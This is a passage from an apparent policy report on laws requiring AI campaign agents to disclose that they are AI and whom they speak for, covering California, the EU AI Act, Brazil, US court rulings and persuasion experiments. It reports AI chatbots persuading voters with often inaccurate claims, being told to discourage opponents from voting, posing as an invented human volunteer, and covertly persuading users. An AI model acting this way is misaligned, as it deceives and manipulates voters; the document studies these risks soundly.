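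AB 410 used the word "autonomously" to exempt bots with some form of human oversight, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025). A campaign could have used this gap by having a volunteer approve hundreds of replies and arguing that it did not have to disclose the bot.

The Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to 2, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 13–0. Microsoft was among the bill's supporters. The Senate Appropriations Committee then warned in its analysis of possibly significant costs to the courts. It put the bill on the suspense file, a holding list for bills that cost money, and on 29 August 2025 declined to release it. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) shows no later action, and the two-year session ended on 30 November 2026, so the bill is dead. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had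 objected that a disclosure rule for all bots, not only deceptive ones, would violate the First Amendment.

### Other American states

The chatbot laws that other states passed in 2025 mostly protect customers and users of companion chatbots. Maine requires a notice when a chatbot used in trade or commerce could pass for a human. Utah requires businesses to disclose that they use AI when a customer asks. Neither law would normally apply to a political agent, because asking for a vote is not a sale, though both might apply to an agent that also sold campaign merchandise.

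New York's law on AI companions and California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, require notices from chatbots that keep up a relationship with the user. A five-minute chat about bus fares would not qualify, but an agent that texted Sam every few days until polling day, remembered the night shifts and asked after the family would be a closer case. Of the state rules mentioned here, only North Dakota's, as NPR describes it, plainly requires a campaign to disclose its use of AI.

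An older Californian rule on telephone calls would give voters more information than any of these, because it requires callers to disclose who they represent as well as any use of an artificial voice. According to the Assembly committee's summary, a call made with an automatic dialling-announcing device must begin with a live person, who gives the name, address and telephone number of any organisation represented, asks for consent to play the recorded message, and says if the recording uses an artificial voice. But the rule was made for recordings, and a voice agent that composes its sentences during the call may not count as such a device.

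### The EU's duty on providers

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that those people are told they are dealing with AI. This duty does not depend on intent or on what the AI is for. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain how the Commission thinks regulators should apply it.

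A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. Fares First would probably be a provider, since the Commission's examples of providers include an organisation that builds a chatbot in-house for its own use. The company that rents out the underlying model is not responsible for the notice, because Article 50 covers AI systems, not models alone.

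If Fares First instead subscribes to a ready-made campaigning agent, the vendor is the provider and must make sure voters are told they are dealing with an AI, whoever its customers are. Fares First is only a deployer, and Article 50(1) places no duty on deployers. Deployers must label certain AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, but a reply to one voter may not count as published.

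This could matter if the group told the vendor's agent to drop its opening notice and call itself Maya. The Commission treats a company as a new provider if it modifies an existing system, for example with new training data, and launches it under its own name. It is unclear whether rewriting the agent's instructions counts as such a modification. If it doesn't, the vendor would be responsible for the missing notice even though its customer removed it.

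The EU rule is harder to avoid than the others in two respects. The AI Act's exemption for purely personal use covers only deployers, so a member of Fares First who built the chatbot herself could not rely on it, whereas in Britain she would not owe an imprint. Human oversight is also a weaker excuse than it would have been under AB 410. The duty applies even if someone could step in, unless people properly review and send the replies themselves, as the voter's main correspondents.

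### When one notice is enough

Providers need not give a notice if a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission would limit this exception to cases where an average member of the likely audience has almost no doubt of that, such as a coding assistant sold only to professional developers. People's general awareness that chatbots exist is not enough. A provider cannot rely on the exception at all if the system is open to the public, including children, the elderly and people who know little about AI. An agent that talks to voters will therefore almost always need a notice.

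The notice must come no later than the first interaction, and it must be specific. Calling the chatbot an "assistant" is too vague, and so is a line at the foot of the page saying the website's services use AI. A voice agent must say that it is an AI, since a tone at the start of the call is not enough by itself. The Commission suggests reminders during longer calls where appropriate.

In most cases, one prominent notice before the first exchange is enough. In riskier contexts, the Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary. It lists vulnerable users, long conversations in sensitive or immersive settings, emotional dependence, cases where people need to keep control over what AI agents do, and subjects on which users are more likely to be misled, such as money, insurance, law and health, but it does not list elections.

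The Commission's examples arguably cover political persuasion, since the list begins with "in particular" and is therefore open. The Commission also gives harm to democratic processes as a reason for the whole Article. An agent that texts an entire constituency will also reach elderly and less literate voters, who are on the list. But almost any public chatbot reaches people in those groups, and if that were enough to require more than one notice, a single notice would hardly ever be enough. A regulator would probably accept one notice for a short political chat, but might expect more from an agent that kept returning to the same voter.

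In any context, the system must disclose that it is an AI when someone asks or when the exchange suggests that the person is confused about this. If Sam writes "you must be frozen, standing out there all day", the agent has to correct the mistake without being asked, which SB 1001 does not require.

### Does "on whose behalf" mean the sponsor?

The Commission says AI agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". Read literally, this requires an agent to name its sponsor as well as saying it is an AI. The Fares First agent would have to name the group, even though the EU's political advertising rules require no label on an in-house chatbot.

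The legal basis for requiring an AI agent to name the group it speaks for is thin. Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system, and when the Commission sets out what the notice must contain, it also mentions only that the speaker is artificial. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider fined because its agent said "I'm an AI" without adding "for Fares First" would have good grounds for appeal. Still, the guidelines were written for the national authorities that enforce the Act, and a vendor that would rather avoid a dispute can easily add the name.

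It is also unclear which systems count as agents. The Commission's examples of what agents do are making bookings, managing correspondence, negotiating contracts and buying things, and it lists chatbots separately. Software that texts 6,000 people and follows up on their replies is managing correspondence, so it seems to be an agent. A chat window that waits for visitors may be only a chatbot, which would have to say that it is an AI but not whose AI it is.

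It is also unclear which person the agent must name. The examples mostly concern transactions, where the other side needs to know who will be bound by the deal, and the Commission's stated reasons are delegated authority and accountability. An agent working for a political front group could satisfy those concerns by naming the group. Unlike the EU's label on paid political advertising, the guidelines do not require the agent to say who controls the group or to give an address. Sam might learn only that the agent speaks for the Ward 4 Neighbours' Forum. This part of the guidelines also does not require the agent to reveal what it has been told to achieve.

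### Brazil's rules for campaigns

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, the TSE, writes detailed rules for each election. Since 2024, these rules have required campaigns that use chatbots or avatars to communicate with people to disclose this under the same article that governs other synthetic content. The notice must be explicit, prominent and accessible, and must say that the content was fabricated or manipulated and with what technology. The requirement remained in force for the October 2026 election. The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which amended the article in March, sets the sanction for violating it as immediate removal of the content or suspension of the service.

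The duty to disclose falls on whoever is responsible for the campaign material, even if they rent the agent from a vendor. In the EU, renting it would shift the duty to the vendor. No proof of intent is needed. In disputes over synthetic content, a judge may reverse the burden of proof when the manipulation is too hard for the complainant to demonstrate. The campaign must then show how it used AI, at which stages, and that the information was true. In California, the accuser would have to prove most of this and the campaign's state of mind.

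In Brazil, a chatbot may not simulate a conversation with the candidate "or another real person", even with a notice. An agent that texts voters as the candidate, which Rifkin's firm worries about in the United States, would therefore be unlawful in Brazil. It is less clear whether the ban covers Maya, an invented volunteer. If "real person" means an identifiable individual, she is allowed with a notice, but if it means any human being, she is not.

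Under the 2026 resolution, the rules on electoral propaganda also do not apply to messages that an individual sends consensually, in private or in restricted groups. A supporter who connected an AI agent to a personal WhatsApp account might claim that exemption, but a court could find that the software, not the supporter, was sending the messages.

The same resolution bars companies that offer AI systems from letting them rank or recommend candidates, express political opinions or favour a party, directly or indirectly, even when the user asks. Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026), in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, welcome the ban on behalf of Brazilian civil society groups. They cite a survey in which 9.7% of Brazilians already used chatbots as a source of information, and worry that wrong answers given in private escape public scrutiny. Telecomlive's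 *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reported about six months before the vote that chatbots were still answering requests for voting advice.

Taken literally, the ban might also cover a campaign's own agent, which is built to recommend a candidate. The 2024 notice rule would then have little effect, since a chatbot that may not favour anyone is of little use to a campaign. Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the resolution, described the aim as keeping algorithms from interfering in how people decide their vote, which best fits general-purpose assistants. It is harder to decide whether the ban covers a company that hosts persuasive agents for many campaigns. The ban seems to apply because the company offers an AI system that recommends candidates, but each of its customers could run the same software in-house with only a notice.

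## Court rulings on forced disclosure in political speech

In the United States, anyone required to give one of these notices can challenge the requirement in court as compelled speech, meaning speech the state forces a person to make. The First Amendment protects the choice of what to leave out as well as what to say. Judges still allow many forced statements, but the government must justify each one, and the outcome often depends on how strictly judges review the requirement.

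### Three levels of review

Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that it has a compelling reason for the rule and that no less restrictive measure would work. Courts use this test for laws that single out speech because of its topic or message, and few laws pass it.

Courts usually apply exacting scrutiny to laws that make campaigners reveal who funds them. The government must show a "substantial relation" between the disclosure and a "sufficiently important" interest. Willamette Law Online's *No On E v. David Chiu* (2023) quotes this test from the Supreme Court's Citizens United decision. Telling voters who paid for an advert is a sufficiently important interest.

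The most lenient test for forced disclosure comes from Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. Under it, a state may require a seller to disclose plain facts if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. A state probably could not rely on Zauderer to justify a disclosure rule for a campaign chatbot, because the chatbot sells nothing.

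The term "exacting scrutiny" can mislead because the U.S. Supreme Court has used it for tests of different strictness. In McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), the Court required a law to be narrowly tailored to an overriding state interest, which is close to strict scrutiny. The Citizens United version is easier to satisfy. The Court tightened that version in Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021) by requiring narrow tailoring, though not the least restrictive means.

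### A leaflet and a film

In April 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax at a public meeting in Ohio. According to the FEC's summary of the case, some were unsigned, though state law required the name and address of whoever issued them. Ohio fined her $100. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n* (1995), reasoning that an author's decision to stay anonymous is part of deciding what to say. Scalia pointed out in dissent that every state except California had a similar law.

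Fifteen years later the Court upheld a very similar duty. Citizens United, a non-profit corporation, wanted to advertise its film attacking Hillary Clinton without the federal disclaimer saying who was responsible for the advert. It complained that the disclaimer would take up four seconds of each advert, when two of the adverts lasted only ten. The 2010 decision is famous for freeing corporations to spend money on elections, but eight of the nine justices upheld the disclaimer.

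Citizens United did not overrule McIntyre, so both decisions stand. McIntyre was one person spending a modest amount of her own money, and Ohio's law covered every leaflet, even those about a referendum. Citizens United was buying broadcast adverts that named a candidate. Much campaigning falls between the two. *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) calls the limits unclear and notes that Justices Scalia and Thomas both thought McIntyre and a 2010 case on referendum petitions should have had the same outcome, although Scalia would have upheld both laws and Thomas neither.

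### A sponsor notice on a chatbot

Of the three notices, sponsor disclosure has the strongest precedent. Citizens United upheld a sponsor disclaimer for television ads, and voters' interest in knowing who is speaking also applies outside television. If a candidate or political committee runs the agent, a court would probably uphold a requirement for a short notice.

Courts are more likely to reject a long notice. In NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), the Supreme Court rejected a California law on notices at pregnancy centres, partly because a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to carry a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages. A year later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected a San Francisco health warning that would have filled 20% of each soft-drink advert.

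The same court was more lenient towards rules on disclosing campaign funding. San Francisco made political committees list their top donors on their adverts and, where a donor was itself a committee, that committee's top donors too. In *No on E v. David Chiu* (2023), the Ninth Circuit let this stand under exacting scrutiny and held that the disclaimer was not too big for larger adverts. The challengers' lawyers at the Institute for Free Speech protested in *No on E v Chiu Petition for Rehearing en Banc* that the judges had approved far more forced speech than the soft-drink warning involved, and had done so under a tougher test. The court refused to rehear the case. One of the campaign's main donors withdrew because of the disclaimer, according to the Cato Institute's *No on E v. Chiu*, which opposes the rule.

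For an agent that texts voters, the result could depend on whether the court compares the notice to a single message or to the whole conversation. In the invented message to Sam, the words "on behalf of Reyes for Council, 12 Mill Street" take 46 characters, or 29% of a 160-character SMS. If the agent sends twelve full texts and includes the notice once, it takes up about 2% of what the agent sends. A court that looked at the whole conversation would have little reason to call the notice burdensome.

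Fares First is a harder case. It has five members, a small budget and no candidate behind it, so it resembles McIntyre more than Citizens United. A member acting alone would have an even stronger claim. The state would answer that a chatbot reaches far more people than McIntyre could, but the McIntyre decision rested on the author's freedom and set no limit on audience size, so the group might well win.

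Who has to give the notice also matters. After Russian interference in the 2016 election, Maryland required online platforms, including newspaper websites, to publish details of who bought political adverts and keep records for state inspectors. In Washington Post v. McManus (2019), the federal appeals court that covers Maryland blocked the law for the newspapers that sued. The court objected that the duty fell on publishers, who could avoid it by refusing political adverts, as Google had already done in Maryland. Unlike a duty on Fares First itself, a notice duty on a news site that embeds the Fares First chatbot would meet the same objection. A vendor such as Convos falls in between, because its software writes the campaign's words.

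### Labels on AI material: California and Hawaii

No Supreme Court decision covers requirements that an AI disclose that it is an AI. The closest rulings concern deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), by June 2026 more than 30 states had laws on AI-generated media that apply to political adverts, most commonly requiring a label.

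California's AB 2839 banned deceptive audio and video that was likely to harm a candidate, and allowed satire only with a label. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advert with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California applied strict scrutiny and struck the law down on First Amendment grounds. Judge John Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections, but found it had not shown that milder measures would fail. The label had to be so large that it could fill the screen. Mendez wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke". His order protects only Kohls and the two other plaintiffs from enforcement of AB 2839.

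The main 2026 ruling on AI notices in political material is *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), in which the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii on 30 January struck down a state law similar to California's. The law's penalties did not apply to media that carried a disclaimer, which in a video had to appear throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. The court held that the disclaimer requirement compelled speech and changed the message, so strict scrutiny applied. Hawaii settled in May and paid more than $118,000 in legal fees, according to the case page of ADF, which represented the plaintiffs. The settlement makes an appeal ruling unlikely. Wiley's alert attributes the defeat of both laws to missing exemptions for satire, but California's law had one, and Judge Mendez objected to the label it required.

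Neither law would have applied to Maya, the Fares First chatbot, because typed messages from an invented person do not show a real person doing or saying anything. The courts' reasoning could still apply to her, since both held that even a pure transparency rule gets strict scrutiny if it compels noncommercial speech. A notice required only in election conversations also depends on the topic, which usually triggers strict scrutiny.

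There are good reasons to expect a different result for a campaign chatbot, however. Mendez refused California's request to use the lighter campaign-finance test, partly because labels spoil satirists' creative work. That reason doesn't apply to a candidate's agent answering questions about buses. He added that transparency laws would get strict scrutiny even in campaign finance, but this is hard to reconcile with No on E, which applied exacting scrutiny to disclaimers on political adverts and binds federal trial courts in California and Hawaii.

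The milder measures that the judges preferred also work less well for private conversations with AI agents. Judge Mendez pointed to crowd-sourced fact-checks on social media, and the Hawaii court to counter-speech, voter education and existing laws such as defamation. Nobody can attach a fact-check to a private conversation they have never seen. Education can teach people that some campaign texts come from machines, but not which ones. Defamation law does not help either, because an AI agent's claim to be human damages nobody's reputation. A notice of a few words would probably survive exacting scrutiny, and the state would have a respectable argument even under strict scrutiny.

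Legislators could try to avoid strict scrutiny by writing disclosure laws that cover bots on every topic. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, suggests widening the commercial half of California's bot law so that it no longer appears to target political speech. Lamo and Calo point out that a law for all bots would also cover artists whose work depends on the audience not knowing whether a person is behind it, and it is hard to see what public interest would justify that. They prefer a separate rule for each kind of harm, even though an election rule would then face strict scrutiny.

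Some labelling duties are still in force. California's AB 2355 requires political committees to label AI adverts "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media*. Neither California judgment concerned this law, and campaign-finance law already regulates such committees. Oregon's labelling law may be tested. OPB's *Oregon's law on AI-generated political ads faces test* (2026) reports that state officials were investigating Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican who had run for Congress, over unlabelled AI adverts. Lockwood says the state is censoring him.

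In February 2026, an appeals court let Minnesota keep enforcing its deepfake law because the legislator who sued had waited 16 months to ask for its suspension, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The ruling offers very little support for mandatory notices, since it was based on that delay and the law is a ban.

### AB 2655 and Section 230

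California's AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label deceptive election material that their users posted. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for what other people post and overrides conflicting state laws. *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) barred the state from enforcing AB 2655 against X and the video site Rumble on that ground, and left their constitutional claims undecided.

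The state then agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any service that Section 230 protects, including Facebook and YouTube. Under the same court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), that promise ends if an appeals court vacates the judgment.

The AB 2655 judgment therefore leaves open whether a state can make a campaign label its own chatbot. It is also uncertain whether Section 230 would protect the company that supplies the chatbot. Section 230 covers content that somebody else provides, and a company whose model composes each reply has arguably provided the content itself. Requiring the campaign to label the chatbot would avoid both that dispute and the objection in McManus.

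### The anonymity objection

An AI-identity notice does not name anybody, so it seems compatible with McIntyre. Lamo and Calo argue, however, that enforcing the requirement can unmask anonymous speakers. They imagine a Twitter account that keeps replying to a local politician's followers with the same criticism. The politician suspects a bot and complains to a prosecutor, who can find out only by tracing whoever runs the account. If it is a person, she has broken no law but has lost her anonymity. The laws and bills they examined gave her no way to prove that she was human without revealing her identity.

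When Lamo and Calo wrote in 2019, most people accused of being bots could prove they were human by holding a conversation, because chatbots were poor at that. Lamo and Calo expected this defence to weaken, and it has, since AI agents now hold fluent conversations with voters. People are therefore easier to accuse falsely than in 2019, and they find it harder to clear themselves.

To protect anonymity, a platform or trusted third party could certify that an account is human without publishing a name, though Lamo and Calo note that a prosecutor would not have to accept the certificate. Legislators could also write the law narrowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* raises the same concern about anonymity but offers California's bot law as a possible template. An early draft of that law would have given platforms 72 hours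 to decide whether a reported account was a bot, which would have invited people to report opponents they wanted silenced. The legislature removed that duty and limited the law to sales and elections. Lamo and Calo accept that protecting elections can justify requiring a notice on bots used specifically for electioneering.

The objection is weakest for agents that campaigns buy, because a candidate or registered committee already has to name itself in public, so an investigation reveals no secret identity. It is strongest when the suspect is an unregistered individual with strong opinions, whom a prosecutor could easily mistake for an AI agent. A law that covered only registered campaigners would protect such people, but it would also leave out anonymous operators.

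### An intent notice

No precedent supports making a speaker announce that it is trying to persuade. The closest Supreme Court decision, Riley v. National Federation of the Blind (1988), weighs against such a requirement. North Carolina made professional fundraisers tell people, before asking for money, what share of past donations had reached the charities. The Court struck down the rule but said that a state could require fundraisers to disclose their professional status. By analogy, a state has a better chance of defending a rule that makes an agent disclose that it is an AI than one that makes it open with a fact chosen to put the listener on guard.

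Supporters could reply that "I've been told to persuade you to vote for Dana Reyes" is a fact that anyone can check against the agent's instructions. It is also more factual than the graphic cigarette warnings that Lamo and Calo discuss, which one appeals court rejected as telling people how to live. But the state would still be writing the campaign's opening line, and a human volunteer with the same instructions could leave it out. The state would also have to show that a sponsor notice was not enough. That would be very difficult when the sponsor is Reyes for Council, whose name already reveals its aim, and easier when it is the Ward 4 Neighbours' Forum.

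Lin's proposal that sponsors keep their agents' instructions for regulators raises a different question, because voters hear nothing extra. In the relevant case, Americans for Prosperity, the Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the attorney general every year, because the state hardly used the lists and could have asked for them when it needed them. A duty to produce an agent's instructions on request avoids this problem, but campaigns would still object that the instructions reveal their strategy.

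### Canada and Europe

Canadian and European courts are less suspicious of the state when they weigh the same interests. The Canadian Charter allows reasonable limits on expression that the government can justify in a free and democratic society. In Harper v. Canada (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld limits on outside groups' spending on election advertising, and requirements that these groups register, identify themselves on adverts and report their donors. In 2017 it upheld a British Columbia rule that sponsors of election adverts must register however little they spend. It interpreted the rule as not covering people who express their own views with homemade signs, which might also protect someone who built her own chatbot.

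The European Convention on Human Rights permits restrictions on expression that are "necessary in a democratic society". In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight, and a disclosure notice is a much milder restriction than a ban. But in 1998 the Court ruled against Britain for prosecuting an anti-abortion campaigner under a law that let outsiders spend only £5 on leaflets about a candidate. In 2024 it ruled against Russia for making critics label their publications as the work of "foreign agents", which stigmatised them. None of these cases involved an automated speaker, but a short notice naming the sponsor or saying that the speaker is an AI would probably be lawful under either system.

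## Experiments on how far an AI conversation moves voters

Judges will ask a government defending a disclosure notice what harm the notice prevents. The answer depends partly on how much a conversation with an AI agent can sway voters. Researchers have measured this in several large experiments, but nearly all the experiments paid participants, whereas a voter who gets a campaign text can ignore it.

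### The effect of a single conversation

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Nature*, December 2025), reports experiments run before three national elections. The experiments involved 2,306 Americans in 2024, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025. Participants said which issue or quality mattered most to them and why, then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates, chosen at random. Before and after the conversation, they placed themselves on a 0 to 100 scale between the two candidates and said how they would vote.

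The table compares people who met one candidate's chatbot with people who met the rival's.

| Election | Gap in candidate preference (scale points) | Gap in stated vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States 2024 | 2.9 | 3.1 for Harris, 2.2 for Trump |
| Canada 2025 | 10.0 | 8.4 for Carney, 9.8 for Poilievre |
| Poland 2025 | 9.9 | 9.5 for Trzaskowski, 6.3 for Nawrocki |

These gaps compare two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so they overstate the effect of either one. Among Canadians who talked with the pro-Carney chatbot, the share intending to vote for Carney rose by 5.0 percentage points during the chat. The Mila policy brief's figure of one in 11 Canadians switching to Carney is closer to the gap between the chatbots than to this change. In the United States, the pro-Harris chatbot added 2.1 points to Harris's share and the pro-Trump chatbot added 1.4 points to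 Trump's.

The effect in the American experiment was small, though large for a presidential race. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 scale points towards Harris, about four times the effect of traditional adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. People probably move further on questions they have thought about less. Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelics, in which strong opponents talked with a chatbot that argued either for legalisation or that cats are better than dogs. The legalisation chatbot moved opponents 14.8 points, though only 99 people took part in that comparison.

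All the participants knew that they were talking to an AI. The Americans also read beforehand that it was neutral and non-judgemental, and learned only at the debriefing that it had instructions to persuade them. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the journal's press release, says that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, but the paper's supplement is the better authority because it describes the procedure step by step. The effects in the table therefore occurred after everyone had received an AI-identity disclosure and the Americans had received the opposite of an intent disclosure.

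*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* the same week, reports a much larger set of experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Conversations ran from two to ten turns and lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation, so the results measure the effect of one chatbot. The paper gives these results in percentage points, but they are points on a 0-to-100 scale of average agreement with a statement.

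The main models moved people by roughly 9 to 12 scale points. Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message by the same AI, without a chat. GPT-4o's message moved them by 6.1 points and its conversation by 2.9 more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved them by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 more. Talking therefore added about half as much again to what a good leaflet would do. (The paper puts GPT-4o's gain at 41%, but 2.9 is 48% of 6.1.)

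By contrast, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) report in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments were larger and could detect smaller differences, so they deserve more weight. They are also the best evidence for treating a persuasive agent differently from a leaflet, though the difference is one of degree.

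*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by almost the same amount. A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by researchers at Oxford, the London School of Economics and the AI Security Institute, found that AI was more persuasive than skilled, well-rewarded people and more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Experts who had trained against the AI could match it only when the researchers held it to human typing speed and message length. The 2026 comparisons were all in text, so they do not show that an agent would be more persuasive than a canvasser on a doorstep.

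### What lasts, and what people do next

Most of the effect fades. Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later and estimated that about a third of the shift in candidate preference remained, or about one scale point. If everyone who did not reply had returned to their original opinion, about a quarter would remain. But when they compared the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups directly, the remaining difference in candidate preference was too small to distinguish from zero. There is better evidence of lasting effects on issues. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect was still present after a month. A campaign would therefore do best to hold its conversations shortly before polling day, when a regulator has the least time to act on a missing disclosure notice.

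A change of opinion matters to a campaign only if it leads someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to an AI gets people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Participants who agreed to sign had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Compared with talking to an AI about a neutral topic, talking to it about the petition raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

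The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Telling the model to supply information changed opinions most but was the least effective of eight strategies at getting people to sign, although it still added 16.2 points. The opinion changes came mainly from people who had not supported the cause, and the extra signatures mainly from people who already did. This fits Lin and colleagues' findings on turnout. In their American experiment, each chatbot raised its own side's stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The chatbots were also instructed to discourage the other side from voting, for instance by saying that one vote makes no difference, but this had no measurable effect.

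An agent may therefore be most useful for getting sympathisers to act. In that case, the side it favours would be less hidden than the fact that it is trying to persuade them. However, signing a petition is a small commitment, and no one in these experiments had to go to a polling station.

### Facts persuade, and they get less accurate

The chatbots persuaded mainly by presenting many facts. When Lin and colleagues forbade them to use facts and evidence, the gap in candidate preference fell from 10.0 scale points to about 4 in Canada, and from 9.9 to about 2 in Poland. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight ways of instructing a model, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best. That instruction moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

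Training a model to persuade helped even more in some cases, by as much as 51%. The most successful method used a second model, trained on past conversations to predict which replies change minds. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that the second model rated highest. This made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024. Models of that size can run on a laptop. An operator who used one would be the provider, so there would be no separate vendor to add the notice that the EU requires from providers.

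Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference. Giving the model a participant's opinions, and in some versions their age, gender and party, added about 0.4 scale points to an effect of 8.5. In the Polish experiment, telling the chatbot not to adapt to the participant reduced the gap by 1.6 points, which could be due to chance. The EU's requirement of consent for targeting would therefore remove only a small part of an agent's influence, even if it applied to chatbots.

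The more persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI with web access check more than 466,000 claims and validated its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. The AI rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was instructed to use information and 78% under the other instructions.

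The researchers also estimated a worst case, in which a chatbot combined the best model, training, instructions and personal data. The average shift was 15.9 scale points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. Waldron quotes Rand, one of the senior researchers, describing the second figure as a "striking 25 percentage points", but it is also in scale points. Such a chatbot made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. That is nearly seven false or doubtful claims in a few minutes, compared with about one in the average conversation.

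The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, since instructing a model to make things up made it slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made less accurate claims in all three countries, by 22.5 points out of 100 in the United States and by much less in Canada and Poland.

None of the three notices would correct a false claim, and a voter who knows the sponsor may still be unable to tell which seven claims are wrong. A rule requiring the campaign to keep transcripts would help more here, because a fact-checker could at least read them.

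### Voters can walk away

The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. A referee reviewing Rand's *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* for *Nature* objected that someone willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than real voters, who are distracted, cynical or reluctant. The researchers largely agree, and Rand told Waldron that getting people to engage at all is hard.

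Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of winning a vote with a chatbot. They spent $199.74 on Meta adverts inviting people to talk to one and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including computing costs. If one conversation in twenty wins a vote, the rate their survey experiment suggested would last a month, each vote costs $74. Recruiting through a paid survey site lowered this to $48. They estimated that ordinary YouTube adverts cost $100 per vote won.

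The comparison is heavily skewed towards chatbots because it treats them as equally effective on real voters and paid participants, but counts only 1% of an advert's laboratory effect. That 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts, whose median was 14%. At 14%, an advert would cost about $7 per vote won, roughly a tenth of the chatbot's cost. The dollar figures mainly show how much the result depends on the share of the effect that remains outside the experiment, which nobody has measured for a campaign's chatbot.

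Their figures for reach are more useful. Of 8,253 people who saw a Meta advert offering $1 for a chat, 73 sent the chatbot two or more messages, or about nine in a thousand. That is within the range of five to twenty in a thousand that Vector Political's figures imply for campaign texts. At those rates, a campaign that texted 100,000 people would get 500 to 2,000 long conversations. If each hundred conversations won two votes, as in the American experiment, it would gain 10 to 40 votes. At the Canadian rate of five to seven, it would gain 25 to 140. Gains of that size can decide a council seat but rarely a national election. These estimates hold only if people who reply to a campaign are as open to persuasion as people in a survey.

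The best field evidence concerns a different kind of agent, an everyday assistant that covertly tries to persuade its users. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, one group's chatbot began to argue against each user's opinion on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used the ordinary version and, at the end, had one openly persuasive conversation on the topic.

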